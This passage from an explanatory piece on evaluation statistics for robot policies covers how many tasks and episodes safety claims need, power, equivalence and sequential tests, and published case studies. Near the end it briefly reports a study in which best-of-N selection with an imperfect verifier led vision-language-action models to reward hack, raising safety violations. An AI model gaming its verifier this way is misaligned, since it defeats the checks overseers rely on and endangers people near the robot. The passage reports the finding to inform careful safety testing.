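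Resampling is unreliable with very few tasks. With tasks A, B and C, there are only 27 equally likely ways to draw three tasks, and the 95% interval runs from −2 to 20 points, the results for the worst and best observed tasks. The t interval for the same data was −22 to 36. Resampling can never produce an average outside the range of the tasks tested, so with three tasks it makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

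### The smallest p-value a sign test can reach

The sign test is the simplest test that treats tasks as the units. It counts the tasks the filter improved and those it made worse, ignoring ties. If the filter were as likely to help as to harm on any task, these counts would behave like coin tosses. For Huang and colleagues' selector with π0.5, the split is 32 to 9 and the p-value is about 0.0004.

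With few tasks, the sign test can't give a small p-value even if every task favours the filter. When all T tasks agree, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)^T, the probability that T fair coins all land on the same side. This is 0.25 for three tasks and 0.125 for four, the number on which Sheng and colleagues tested their recovery method. For five tasks it is 0.0625, so the test can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. For six tasks it is 0.031, so the result is significant only if all six agree. If one task goes the other way, the test needs at least nine tasks to reach significance, and a split of 8 to 1 gives 0.039.

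Running more episodes per task doesn't change these limits. A team could run 10,000 episodes on each of five tasks, show conclusively that the filter helps on every one, and still get a p-value of 0.0625. The p-value stays that high because the claim is about the whole population of tasks, and a filter that fails on a large minority of them could still help on all five. If it failed on 40% of the population, it would help on all of five randomly chosen tasks about 8% of the time.

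The t test can give smaller p-values than the sign test with the same number of tasks because it uses the size of each effect and assumes a bell curve. Benefits of 20, 18 and 16 points on three tasks would give a p-value of about 0.004. But with 50 episodes per condition, chance alone moves each estimate by about 7 points, so such close agreement would be largely luck. A permutation test that swaps the "with filter" and "without filter" labels for whole tasks also uses the sizes of the effects without assuming a bell curve, but its smallest possible p-value is the same as the sign test's.

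The limit is tighter for safety data because violations are often rare. If a policy has no violations on a task with or without the filter, that task is a tie, and the sign test drops it. If five of ten tasks have no violations, only five remain for the test.

### How much repetition can achieve on a real shelf

In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) measured how far repetition helps on physical robots. A program designs random layouts for an IKEA shelf with twelve compartments, six empty and six with doors or drawers. Any laboratory can rebuild a layout from its seed. The researchers tested two mobile robots, Stretch 3 and Spot, in laboratories in two countries. An attempt succeeded if the robot opened a door or drawer by at least 10 cm.

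What varies in this study is the shelf layout, with doors and drawers analysed separately, but the mathematics is the same as for tasks. With K layouts and J attempts at each door or drawer, the variance of a robot's average success rate is

(σ²_seed + B/J)/K

where σ²_seed is the variance of the true success rate between layouts and B is the chance variation within one layout. As J grows, the variance approaches σ²_seed/K and can't go lower. This floor corresponds to the term τ²/T in the formula for tasks, and a laboratory can lower it only by building more shelves.

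The two robots made 568 attempts on six to eight layouts each. Gläßer and colleagues used these data to calculate the smallest true difference between the robots that such an experiment would detect with 80% power at a significance level of 0.10.

| | Doors | Drawers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, Spot | 71.1% | 87.9% |
| Success rate, Stretch 3 | 18.0% | 63.5% |
| Difference | 53.1 points | 24.4 points |
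| 95% interval for the difference | 23.4 to 82.8 | 4.2 to 44.6 |
| Smallest detectable difference, separate layouts | 33.3 points | 23.2 points |
| Smallest detectable difference, half the layouts shared | 25.6 points | 18.3 points |

The paper doesn't report σ²_seed, but the last two rows imply that variation between layouts makes up about 82% of the variance for doors and 76% for drawers. Unlimited attempts on the same layouts would lower the smallest detectable difference only from 33.3 to about 30 points for doors and from 23.2 to about 20 for drawers. Doubling the number of layouts would lower it to about 24 points for doors and 16 for drawers. These estimates are rough because they come from so few layouts, but the differences between layouts were large enough to reverse the ranking. Spot was clearly better at drawers overall, yet it succeeded in 65.0% of attempts on one random subset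 of layouts, while Stretch 3 reached 70.7% on another.

Sharing layouts between the robots helps for the same reason as pairing episodes. According to Gläßer and colleagues' formula, the floor disappears if both robots use the same layouts throughout. That holds only if the gap between the robots is the same on every layout. If one robot does poorly with low drawers and the other with high ones, the gap varies between layouts, and sharing layouts doesn't remove that variation.

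In the filter example, the engineers already ran every task both with and without the filter. A task that is dangerous either way raises both collision rates, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. The estimated τ of 9 points measures how much the filter's benefit varies between tasks, and this variation remains however carefully the engineers match the scenes.

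## Why few episodes per task make a failed test hard to read

After correction for three tests, the filter's p-value on task A was above the significance threshold by less than 0.001. A team that reported "no significant effect after correction" would be correct, but many readers would conclude that the filter doesn't work. How much a failed test counts against the filter depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it would have reached significance if the filter did work.

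Suppose the filter lowers the true collision rate on task A from 28% to 8%. With 50 episodes per condition and the Bonferroni threshold for three tests, Fisher's test reaches significance only about 51% of the time. If the filter is useless, the test fails about 99% of the time. Taken alone, a failed test therefore cuts the odds that the filter works this well, rather than not at all, by about half. That is weak evidence against the filter, and the actual counts of 14 and 4 collisions still favour it.

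### How many episodes one test needs

Engineers can work out beforehand how many episodes a comparison needs. For two violation rates, p₁ and p₂, a common approximation for the number of episodes per condition is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ depends on the significance level (1.96 for 0.05 and 2.81 for 0.005) and z₂ on the power (0.84 for 80%). The 0.005 level is the Bonferroni threshold for ten tasks. The table gives results for 80% power.

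| True violation rate without and with the filter | Episodes per condition at 0.05 | Episodes per condition at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 28% and 8% | 54 | 92 |
| 28% and 18% | 274 | 465 |
| 28% and 23% | 1,190 | 2,020 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 3,900 |

The formula is for the z test. Fisher's test is stricter and needs about a dozen more episodes per condition in the first row.

Going from one task to ten raises the number of episodes needed on each task by about 70%, but the size of the effect matters much more. Detecting a 10-point gap takes five times as many episodes as detecting a 20-point gap. The last row is the hardest case for safety work. A filter that halves violations is valuable even if violations are rare, but a test with 50 episodes per condition has almost no chance of detecting its effect.

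Pairing the episodes, by running both policies in the same scenes, can reduce the number needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, says that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs, but that this number depends on how often the two policies' outcomes differ. On task A, about 37 pairs would be enough if the filtered policy collided only in scenes where the unfiltered one also did. If the two never collided in the same scene, the engineers would need about 69 pairs, which is more episodes than they would need without pairing.

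### The same episodes on more tasks

The three-task experiment used 300 episodes, half of them with the filter. The next table shows how Fisher's test performs if engineers divide the episodes evenly among one, three or ten tasks and the filter lowers the collision rate from 28% to 8% on every task.

| Tasks | Episodes per task and condition | Power on each task at 0.05 | Power on each task after Bonferroni |
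|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 | 50 | 68% | 51% |
| 10 | 15 | 16% | 1% |

With ten tasks, a task passes the corrected test only if the robot collides in at least eight of 15 episodes without the filter, even if it never collides with the filter on. At a collision rate of 28%, the robot would collide in only about four. The chance that at least one of the ten tasks passes is about 10%, so the engineers would most likely report no significant effect on any task, even though the filter prevents more than two-thirds of collisions.

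The average over the ten tasks is no less precise, since it still rests on 150 episodes per condition. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) measured how stable such an average is, using 50 episodes of one AI model controlling a robot on each of 54 task variants. It repeatedly drew six episodes per variant at random. The average score was 34.59, and 95% of the draws had averages between 30.65 and 38.51. So 324 episodes place the average within about 4 points, even though six are far too few to judge one variant. Comparing two models with this few episodes per variant would still miss a difference of a few points.

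### Significant on one task and not on another

The filter's effect was significant on task A before correction and far from significant on task B, but this doesn't show that the filter works on bowls and not on task B. Gelman and Stern warned against this inference in a 2006 article, *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*. In their example, one study estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, both with a standard error of 10. The first is clearly significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of about 14, which chance could easily produce.

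To claim that the filter works better on task A than on task B, engineers have to test that difference directly. The benefit is 20 points on task A, with a standard error of 7.4, and 2 points on task B, with a standard error of 7.5. The difference is 18 points, with a standard error of √(7.4² + 7.5²), or about 10.5, which gives a p-value of 0.09.

The filter's benefit was 22 points smaller on task C, where the filtered policy had one more collision than the unfiltered one, than on task A (p = 0.028). But the engineers could have compared any of three pairs of tasks, and multiplying the p-value by three to correct for this gives 0.084. A single test of whether all three benefits are equal gives a p-value of 0.07. The data suggest, but don't establish, that the filter helps more on task A. Detecting a true 18-point difference in benefit between tasks A and B with 80% power would take about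 135 episodes per condition on each task.

Whether the benefit differs between tasks can also depend on how the engineers measure it. If the filter prevents 70% of collisions on every task, it lowers the collision rate by about 20 percentage points on a task where the rate would otherwise be 28%, but by less than 3 points where it would be 4%. With enough episodes, a test would detect a difference between these tasks if it compared the reductions in percentage points, but not if it compared the proportion of collisions prevented.

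### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

The 95% interval for the filter's benefit on task B runs from −13 to 17 points, so the filter might prevent nearly all of the collisions there or cause many more. The p-value of 1.0 therefore doesn't show that the filter is useless on that task.

An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is negligible. Drug regulators rely on such tests to check that a generic drug is absorbed like the original. The usual version has three steps:

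1. Before the experiment, choose a margin, the largest effect that would make no practical difference, such as 5 percentage points in either direction.
2. Test whether the benefit is below 5 points, and separately whether it is above −5 points, each at the 0.05 level.
3. Claim that there is no meaningful effect only if both tests are significant.

The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because both must pass to support the claim. Equivalently, one can compute a 90% interval and check that it lies entirely inside the margin.

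On task B, the 90% interval runs from about −10 to 14 points, so the engineers can't conclude that the filter changes the collision rate, or that any change is smaller than their 5-point margin. If the true collision rate is 17% with or without the filter, they would need about 970 episodes per condition for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within that margin. A margin of 10 points would reduce that to about 240.

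The engineers need to justify the margin, because a wide one can let them call a large effect negligible. With a margin of 15 points, they could already declare that the filter has no meaningful effect on task B. But the observed collision rate without the filter was only 18%, so a benefit of 14 points, which falls within that margin, would mean the filter prevents most collisions.

When a change might be hazardous, such as running a robot faster, the team should have to show that collisions rise by less than a stated margin. At a collision rate of 17%, showing that the rise is less than 5 percentage points takes about 700 episodes per condition. Reporting "no significant increase" takes far fewer episodes, but it isn't enough. The fewer episodes the team runs, the more likely it is to get that result.

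### How thin the evidence from robots is

*RoboLab*, the simulated benchmark, runs ten episodes per task and reports how uncertain its results are. For a policy that succeeds about half the time, the 95% interval on one task extends about 30 percentage points in either direction, and for one that succeeds 90% of the time, it extends about 19. If a policy never breaks a safety rule in ten episodes, its true violation rate could still be as high as 26%.

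Averages over all 120 tasks are much more precise. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of its 1,200 episodes, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points for those tasks. Averages for categories with only a few tasks are less precise than the overall average but more precise than single-task results. π0.5 scored 35.0% on stacking and 28.3% on turning objects to a new orientation, with 60 episodes each, and chance alone could explain that gap.

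*RoboLab* recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about single tasks. This narrows the interval to about 10 points either way when the measured rate is near 50%, which is enough to describe one policy roughly. Two policies with 100 independent episodes each must differ by about 20 points for an 80% chance of a significant result. Detecting a 10-point difference with the same probability takes about 390 episodes per policy.

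Physical experiments rarely include enough episodes to measure success rates precisely. Arkhangelskiy found that they most commonly use 10 to 20 episodes per condition, but he calculates that measuring one success rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 380. Detecting a 5-point difference between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 pairs of episodes. His own benchmark has about 35 episodes for each combination of policy and object, which he acknowledges is well below these figures.

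The Toyota Research Institute team runs each policy for 50 episodes per task on hardware and 200 in simulation. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the team didn't derive these numbers, but endorses the team's warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

### What published averages can prove

Jiang and colleagues had access only to published averages, so the 19.8% of LIBERO record claims that they found significant is a minimum. They worked out which sets of episode outcomes could have produced each pair of averages, then checked whether a one-sided paired test at the 0.05 level would be significant for all, some or none of those sets.

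Suppose a LIBERO suite has ten tasks with 50 episodes each. The old policy succeeds in 95% of the 500 episodes and the new one in 97%, so they fail 25 and 15 times. In the best case for the new policy, the old one also failed in all 15 scenes where the new one did. Only ten pairs then differ, all in the new policy's favour, and the p-value is about 0.001. In the worst case, the two never fail in the same scene, so 40 pairs differ, 25 in favour of the new policy and 15 against, and the p-value is about 0.06. The published averages fit both cases, so the audit counts the claim that the new policy is better as inconclusive.

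If the new policy had succeeded once more, scoring 97.2%, its gain would be significant even in the worst case, and the claim would count as proven. A gain of fewer than three successes can't be significant, whatever the outcomes were. That minimum comes from the approximate test Jiang and colleagues use, and it is lenient, because an exact test would require at least five.

The other benchmarks in the audit had these shares of provable claims:

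| Benchmark | Record claims provably significant |
|---|---|
| SimplerEnv | 19.7% |
| LIBERO | 19.8% |
| RoboCasa | 53.3% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7% |

Jiang and colleagues explain that fewer teams have reported results on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa, so successive records are further apart and the larger gains are easier to prove. The high share for RoboTwin 2.0 therefore doesn't mean that its users are more careful. Sample size probably contributes too. Recent papers run 5,000 episodes per setting on RoboTwin 2.0, compared with 500 per LIBERO suite and 96 on SimplerEnv's four standard tasks for one of its robots.

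The test treats the benchmark's tasks as fixed, so a statistically significant gain applies to those tasks and not to manipulation in general. The test also doesn't correct for the number of teams competing for the record.

If the original teams published the outcome of every episode, anyone could use the paired test to settle most of the inconclusive claims without running a robot. Jiang and colleagues recommend that benchmarks require teams to publish these outcomes and state how large a gain must be to count as an improvement.

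### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

The number of episodes a test needs depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows beforehand, so a fixed sample is often too small or wastefully large. Sequential tests avoid this by stopping early when the evidence is clear. STEP, the sequential test from the earlier comparison of two Octo policies, accepts only success or failure as an outcome. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, N-SCORE, that also accepts graded scores, such as the fraction of a job that the robot completed.

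N-SCORE works like a series of bets on the new policy. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1. After each pair of episodes, with scores between 0 and 1, the stake changes according to

new stake = old stake × [1 + ξ × (new policy's score − old policy's score)]

The number ξ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the stake at risk, and the evaluator must set it before seeing the next pair. The test stops in favour of the new policy when the stake reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 0.05 level. If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

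If ξ stays at 0.5 and each episode either succeeds or fails, a pair multiplies the stake by 1.5 when only the new policy succeeds, halves it when only the old one does, and leaves it unchanged when they tie. Eight wins for the new policy with no losses are enough to reach the target of 20 and stop the test. A Bonferroni correction for ten tasks raises the target to 200, which takes fourteen straight wins. Setting ξ to 1 would double the stake with every win, but a single loss would reduce it to zero permanently. N-SCORE adjusts ξ during the test, using the scores so far.

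Snyder and colleagues applied the tests to recorded episodes from the Toyota Research Institute's study to check whether policies trained broadly and then fine-tuned outperform policies trained on a single task. The table shows how many of the 200 simulated episodes per policy each test needed.

| Simulated task | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Put fruit | 40 | 10 |
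| Separate fruit | 77 | 18 |
| Dump vegetables | 154 | 38 |
| Put container | 169 | 33 |
| Turn upside down | no decision | no decision |

When episodes were scored as success or failure, the sequential tests used about 25% to 35% fewer episodes in simulation and 16% to 25% fewer on physical robots. With partial credit, the savings rose to about 70% and 45%. These percentages are relative to fixed samples of 200 episodes in simulation and 50 on physical robots, which were larger than some tasks needed. All of the savings came from tasks with a clear difference. With partial credit, two-thirds of the simulated episodes still run went to the one task where the test reached no decision.

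A test that reaches no decision after 200 episodes is as ambiguous as any other failed test. One that stops early tends to overstate the true gap, because a lucky run makes it stop sooner. Scoring partial credit also changes what the test measures, since a policy can make more progress on average without finishing the task more often. For a safety filter, engineers could score the force of each contact on a bounded scale, but a lower average force doesn't guarantee fewer dangerous contacts. If the test stops after 23 episodes, even a filter with no violations in them could have a true violation rate of up to 12%.

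The guarantee also requires independent episodes. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated industrial benchmark, robots do several jobs in a row without a scene reset, so a part dropped in the first job can spoil the third. The paper recommends using whole runs as the statistical unit or allowing for the dependence between jobs, and says sequential tests must do the same.

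## Published cases in which further tasks changed the verdict

The safety filter and its three tasks are invented, but published studies show the same pattern. In most of them, the researchers planned all the tasks together and reported them in one paper, so nobody had to withdraw an earlier claim. Readers can still work out what they would have concluded from fewer tasks.

### A recovery method that helped on one task of four

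The clearest case is Sheng and colleagues' corrector, which takes over briefly from π0.5 when the arm slows down, hovers or repeats a motion. π0.5 itself stays frozen, meaning that its weights never change. The team built and used the corrector as follows:

1. In training scenes, a motion planner that knows the exact position of every object attempts a rescue whenever the arm stalls.
2. The team replays each stall several times with and without the rescue. They keep a rescue only if it worked at least once in three tries and π0.5 rarely recovered without it. On the first three tasks, 87 of 175 rescues passed.
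3. A small neural network, the corrector, learns to imitate these rescues and 29 more from a fourth task. It reads only the robot's 14 joint angles and has no camera.
4. In the test, a monitor gives the corrector control for 40 time steps when the arm stalls, then returns control to π0.5.

Sheng and colleagues tested one version of the corrector on four RoboTwin tasks. They planned all four together, rather than adding tasks after a success on one, and wrote down the sample sizes and comparison rules before running the test scenes. Each task had 972 pairs of episodes, one with the corrector and one without, plus a plain re-run of π0.5 as a placebo.

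| Task | Success without the corrector | Change with the corrector | 95% interval | Failures that became successes, corrector / plain re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer a block | 54.0% | +13.5 points | 9.4 to 17.7 | 63.5% / 43.2% |
| Rotate a QR code | 60.8% | +0.6 points | −2.9 to 4.2 | 40.7% / 43.3% |
| Place an object to the left | 38.3% | +2.3 points | −1.0 to 5.6 | 22.5% / 20.8% |
| Place an object to the right | 34.0% | −0.8 points | −4.3 to 2.5 | 21.5% / 21.5% |

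The placebo is especially useful on the QR code task, where the recovery method turned 40.7% of failures into successes but simply running π0.5 again did slightly better.

The result on the hammer task is solid evidence that this corrector can raise the success rate on at least one task. Sheng and colleagues didn't correct for multiple tests, but they point out that this result would still be significant after a correction. Its p-value is below 0.0001, small enough for a Bonferroni correction for 500 tests, about ten times the number of tasks in RoboTwin. The gain was nearly the same when they repeated the experiment on the same scenes, and it ranged from 13.4 to 17.4 points over three training runs of the corrector.

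The results don't support the general claim, or even the weaker claim that the corrector helps on at least two of the four tasks, which has a p-value of about 0.54 (three times the second-smallest p-value, 0.18). Only one of the four tests passed, and the size of the benefit also differs between tasks. The gain on the hammer task is 11.2 points larger than the next largest gain, a difference of more than four standard errors.

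Sheng and colleagues say they haven't shown that the corrector is useless on the other three tasks. The intervals rule out a gain of 5 points or more for rotating the QR code and placing to the right, but allow a gain of up to 5.6 points for placing to the left.

A much simpler recovery method showed the same pattern. When a timer runs out, a script moves the arm back to where it was 120 steps earlier and lets π0.5 try again. This raised success by 15.3 points on the hammer task and changed it by −4.6, −0.9 and +0.3 points on the other three. Sheng and colleagues conclude that whether recovery works depends on the task rather than on the method. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the rescues that the corrector learned from were also retreats.

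A different choice of tasks could easily have changed the paper's verdict. Sheng and colleagues picked the four tasks by hand and screened them first. Two failed the screening, including the hammer task, where the monitor raised too many false alarms, but the researchers overrode the criteria and kept both. If they had kept only the two tasks that passed, the average gain would have been about 1.5 points, with an interval from about −1 to 4, and they would not have found a benefit. If they had tested only the hammer task, they would have reported a success without seeing its limits.

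### How one task can carry an average

Over all 3,888 pairs, the corrector raised success by 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 2.1 to 5.7 and a p-value of 0.000023. That is about 152 more successes than π0.5 alone, and about 131 of them came from the hammer task. Someone who saw only the pooled estimate would wrongly conclude that the corrector gives a small, reliable benefit across tasks.

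A simple check for this problem is a leave-one-task-out analysis, which recalculates the average without each task in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. Sheng and colleagues report the result without the hammer task. The other three rows that omit a task are approximations based on the paper's published intervals.

| Task left out | Average gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 points | 2.1 to 5.7 |
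| Hammer a block | 0.7 points | −1.4 to 2.7 |
| Rotate a QR code | 5.0 points | 2.9 to 7.1 |
| Place an object to the left | 4.4 points | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| Place an object to the right | 5.5 points | 3.3 to 7.6 |

Leaving out the best task always lowers the average, even if all tasks benefit equally, because the best result is usually partly luck. If the true gain had been 3.9 points on all four tasks, leaving out the best would have lowered the average to about 3.3. The average fell to 0.7, which is far too large a drop for luck to explain.

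The four gains that Sheng and colleagues report are enough to calculate a test that treats tasks as the units, though they don't report one. The gains of 13.5, 0.6, 2.3 and −0.8 points have a mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 6.5, so the standard error is about 3.3. The t statistic (the mean divided by its standard error) is about 1.2, and with three degrees of freedom the p-value is about 0.32. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to 14 points. The p-value of 0.000023 comes from the same data but applies only to these four tasks.

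The value of 0.32 should also be treated with some caution, because Sheng and colleagues chose the tasks instead of drawing them at random. Three gains near zero and one far above them also don't fit the bell curve that the t test assumes.

Only gains on other tasks could have supported the general claim. With a larger gain of 50 points on the hammer task and the same results elsewhere, t would fall to about 1.06, because a single extreme value raises the standard deviation along with the mean.

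Leave-one-task-out analysis can miss the problem when several tasks together account for most of the average gain. *RecastVLA* (2026) describes a VLA model that keeps a record of its progress from one decision to the next. On twelve real-robot tasks with 20 trials each, it had 29 more successes than the policy it was compared with, a gain of about 12 points. Three tasks accounted for 26 of the 29, and the other nine gained only 3 successes in 180 trials, or less than 2 points. If the three tasks gained about equally, leaving out any one of them would still leave an average gain of about 9 points, so the result would look robust.

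The gains were concentrated on tasks where the robot has to press buttons in a certain order or a certain number of times. A good explanation is that the buttons look the same after each press, so a policy that sees only the current image can't tell how much of the task it has done. "It helps when the robot can't see its own progress" is a narrower claim than "it helps by 12 points on average", but more useful to someone deciding whether to install the model.

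An average also depends on which tasks it includes. *VioLA* (2026), on a policy for humanoid robots, reports 31 successes in 35 manipulation trials (88.6%). The robot failed all five trials of a separate task, carrying a bottle, and including them lowers the success rate to 77.5%. The paper gives both figures, but a buyer who needs bottles carried couldn't learn from either that the robot never succeeded at it. Five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, so even the verdict on bottle carrying could change with more trials.

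### Verdicts that changed with more episodes

Some of Sheng and colleagues' results changed without any new tasks. The pooled gain was 6.9 points in an earlier round of 768 pairs on development scenes, but 3.9 points on new scenes with the same settings and five times as many pairs. The team had used development scenes to choose which training run of the corrector to use, how long the corrector stays in control, and how fully it replaces π0.5's motions. Choosing the settings that perform best tends to inflate the first estimate. Chance could also explain the drop, because with 768 pairs the standard error is about 2 points.

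The verdict on the QR code task changed as well. Sheng and colleagues propose that anyone who wants to install a recovery method should first run 324 pairs and check whether it rescues enough failures to make up for the successes it spoils. The net change in the success rate is

net change = ρ(1 − b) − βb

where b is the success rate without the corrector, ρ is the share of failures that become successes and β is the share of successes that become failures. The change is positive only if ρ/β is larger than b/(1 − b). When π0.5 succeeds 60.8% of the time, there are 1.55 successes to spoil for every failure to rescue, so ρ must be more than 1.55 times β.

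In the first 324 pairs of the QR code task, ρ/β was 1.31, below the break-even value of 1.72, so the check classified the task as not recoverable. Over all 972 pairs, the ratio was 1.61 and the break-even value was 1.55. The corrector had appeared to do harm in the first pairs, but over the full set it made almost no difference. The check classified the hammer task correctly from the start, with a ratio of 1.84 against a break-even value of 1.08, but it is too noisy to be reliable when the effect is only a few points.

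A similar change occurred in the other direction on the task of placing an object to the right. One training run of the corrector, which the team had rejected on development scenes, gained 11.4 points in the first 324 pairs. It gained 3.1 and 2.8 points in the next two sets of 324, neither significant. Across all three sets, the gain was 5.8 points (p = 0.001). The first set alone would have exaggerated the benefit, but this version may well help a little on a task where the version in the main test showed no gain.

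### Carrying objects higher

A robot that lifts objects higher is less likely to knock them into things, so carry height matters for safety. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) tried to increase the carry height of OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA model with seven billion parameters. They froze the model and trained a small add-on with between 8 and 384 trainable parameters.

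The researchers trained the add-on on two tasks from a LIBERO suite, putting a bowl on a cabinet and putting it on a plate. They then tested it on all ten tasks in the suite, with 50 episodes per task. The table shows the results for the add-on with 256 numbers, trained either with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes and keeps what works, or with a policy-gradient method, which calculates which actions to make more likely.

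| | Unmodified model | Evolution strategy | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra height, bowl on cabinet (trained) | – | 120 mm | 85 mm |
| Extra height, bowl on plate (trained) | – | 135 mm | 44 mm |
| Extra height, bowl on stove (untrained) | – | 74 mm | 55 mm |
| Success on the two trained tasks | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| Success, bowl on stove | 100% | 80% | 98% |
| Success on all eight untrained tasks | 96% | 24% | 54% |

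On the two trained tasks, the add-on looks successful because the robot carries the bowl much higher and still usually finishes the task. Adding the stove task would strengthen that impression, particularly for the policy-gradient version, but this task is the most similar to the trained ones, with the same bowl and a different destination. On the remaining seven tasks, the success rates work out to only about 16% and 48%.

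Tcheng and Zhu also report that the extra height carried over to untrained bowl tasks but only weakly to tasks with a wine bottle or several steps. They give no figures for the weaker results. They trained each version only once, so another training run might transfer better or worse.

The add-on can still be useful at lower strength. At 60% strength, the policy-gradient version still raised carry height by 32 mm on the trained tasks, about half the full effect, and success on the eight untrained tasks recovered to 93%. However, anyone who chooses the strength based on those eight tasks has used them for tuning and needs other tasks to check the result.

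### A repair that spread to two tasks of fifteen

Further tasks sometimes show that a change has wider effects than its designers intended. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) studied a version of π0.5 that was told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl. It usually dropped the cube before reaching the bowl, apparently because it applied "in the bowl" only to the banana. A clearer instruction fixed this, so they calculated a change to the model's weights that reproduces the instruction's effect. In 128 new scenes, this change raised successes from 27 to 106.

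They then tried the edited model on 15 other tasks. Success rose from 22 to 44 of 64 episodes for picking up eyeglasses, and from 8 to 36 of 64 for putting the cube to the left of the bowl. Both increases remain significant after Holm's correction for 15 tests (uncorrected p = 0.00068 and 0.0000043). But the model never put the cube to the right of the bowl in 32 episodes, with or without the edit. A team that added only one of these two cube tasks would have concluded that the edit helps with spatial instructions if it chose "left", and that it doesn't if it chose "right".

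Abbas and Seraj found no significant change on the other 13 tasks. This is weak evidence that the edit is harmless, because at least one of these comparisons had only 16 pairs. With 16 pairs, McNemar's test can't detect harm unless the edited model fails in at least six more episodes than the unedited model. The largest apparent loss was on a task with butter and a raisin box, where successes fell from 14 of 16 to 10. When the researchers re-ran the unedited model in the same scenes, it succeeded only 8 times, so the loss could easily be noise.

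### The nearest cases in robot safety

Most of these studies measured task success, not safety violations. One result from Sheng and colleagues suggests a possible hazard. On the task of placing an object to the left, the scripted retreat spoiled more successes than a plain re-run did, by 12.6 points (interval 0.8 to 24.2). They warn that a retreat at the wrong moment could cause a collision on a physical robot, but they ran everything in simulation and didn't count collisions.

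A brief search of preprints from December 2025 onwards found no robot-safety result that researchers first reported on one task and later revised after testing others. Such a case may exist elsewhere. Perhaps few teams retest published safety results on more tasks.

Some safety studies have found different results on different tasks. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) covers robots for chemistry laboratories, where a spill can't be undone. It compares a single policy, an ensemble of policies that act together, and a hybrid approach that can call in a backup controller. On a lifting task, an ensemble of ten policies had no safety violations. The hybrid approach reduced safety failures on the other tasks but did not bring the same benefit on an insertion task. Insertion was also the most dangerous task. With a single policy, only about 16% of the failed attempts at it were timeouts, and the rest were safety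 failures. A team that tested only lifting would have missed this danger.

In the second example, a method for choosing a robot's actions can itself cause violations. The robot generates several candidate actions, and a verifier, a program that predicts how good each one is, chooses among them. Adding candidates can improve the choice, but it also gives the robot more chances to find an action that the verifier wrongly rates highly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with an imperfect verifier. On tasks about human safety, going from 30 to 75 candidates raised the share of episodes with a violation from 13% to 20% and lowered the share completed safely from 77% to 64%. The pattern was weaker on obstacle-avoidance tasks, so an engineer who had tested only those could have concluded that extra candidates carry little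 risk.

### Added tasks in automated research

A study from outside robotics comes closer to a reversal over time. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *One Run Is Not an Idea*, examined AI systems that turn research ideas into programs and keep the idea whose program scores best. An idea may win only because its program happened to be good, a risk Ning and colleagues call the implementation lottery.

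The researchers compared two setups for having an AI model write the programs. "Bounded" allows at most four calls to the model, while "Agentic" lets it work more freely in an editing session. On each data set, the model wrote three programs for each of four ideas under each setup. The researchers picked a winning idea using one program per idea, then checked whether the same idea won on the average of the other two. They did this three times per data set and counted how often the winner changed.

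| Data sets | Winner changed, Bounded | Winner changed, Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| First six | 4 of 18 (22%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
| Seven more | 6 of 21 (29%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| All 13 | 10 of 39 (26%) | 17 of 39 (44%) |

After six data sets, Bounded looked far more reliable than Agentic. Fisher's test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.018, but this is too low because the three decisions on each data set are not independent. On the seven additional data sets, Agentic was slightly more reliable. Ning and colleagues analysed all 13 data sets, treating each as one unit, found a p-value of 0.19 and concluded that neither setup was consistently more reliable.

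In a follow-up, the researchers compared judging an idea by the average score of five programs with judging it by the best of the five. They measured how much accuracy each rule lost compared with choosing the best idea, with penalties for programs that failed. On twelve data sets with the Bounded setup, judging by the average lost 0.23 points and judging by the best program lost 0.41. The researchers had decided to add six more data sets after seeing earlier results from those twelve. On the six new data sets, the order reversed, and judging by the average lost 1.00 points while judging by the best program lost 0.10.

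Most of the reversal comes from one data set, CNAE-9, where judging by the average lost 5.3 points. That loss accounts for 0.89 of the 1.00 points. On the other five new data sets, the same rule lost about 0.13 points on average. Ning and colleagues had planned four comparisons between rules of this kind over all 18 data sets, and none was significant after Holm's procedure.

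## How many tasks a safety claim needs

In the earlier example of ten tasks with 50 clean episodes each, the engineers could claim that none of the ten had a violation rate above 5.8%. A buyer will also use the robot for untested jobs, and what the engineers can claim about those depends mostly on how many tasks they tested.

### The share of unsafe tasks

The engineers first need a stated task population, such as a manufacturer's list of 200 household jobs, and a random sample from it. The next section considers whether benchmark tasks are such a sample. The engineers also need to define an unsafe task. They can define it as one on which the policy's true violation rate exceeds a limit fixed in advance. Defining it as a task on which a violation can happen wouldn't work, because no number of episodes without a violation can rule that out.

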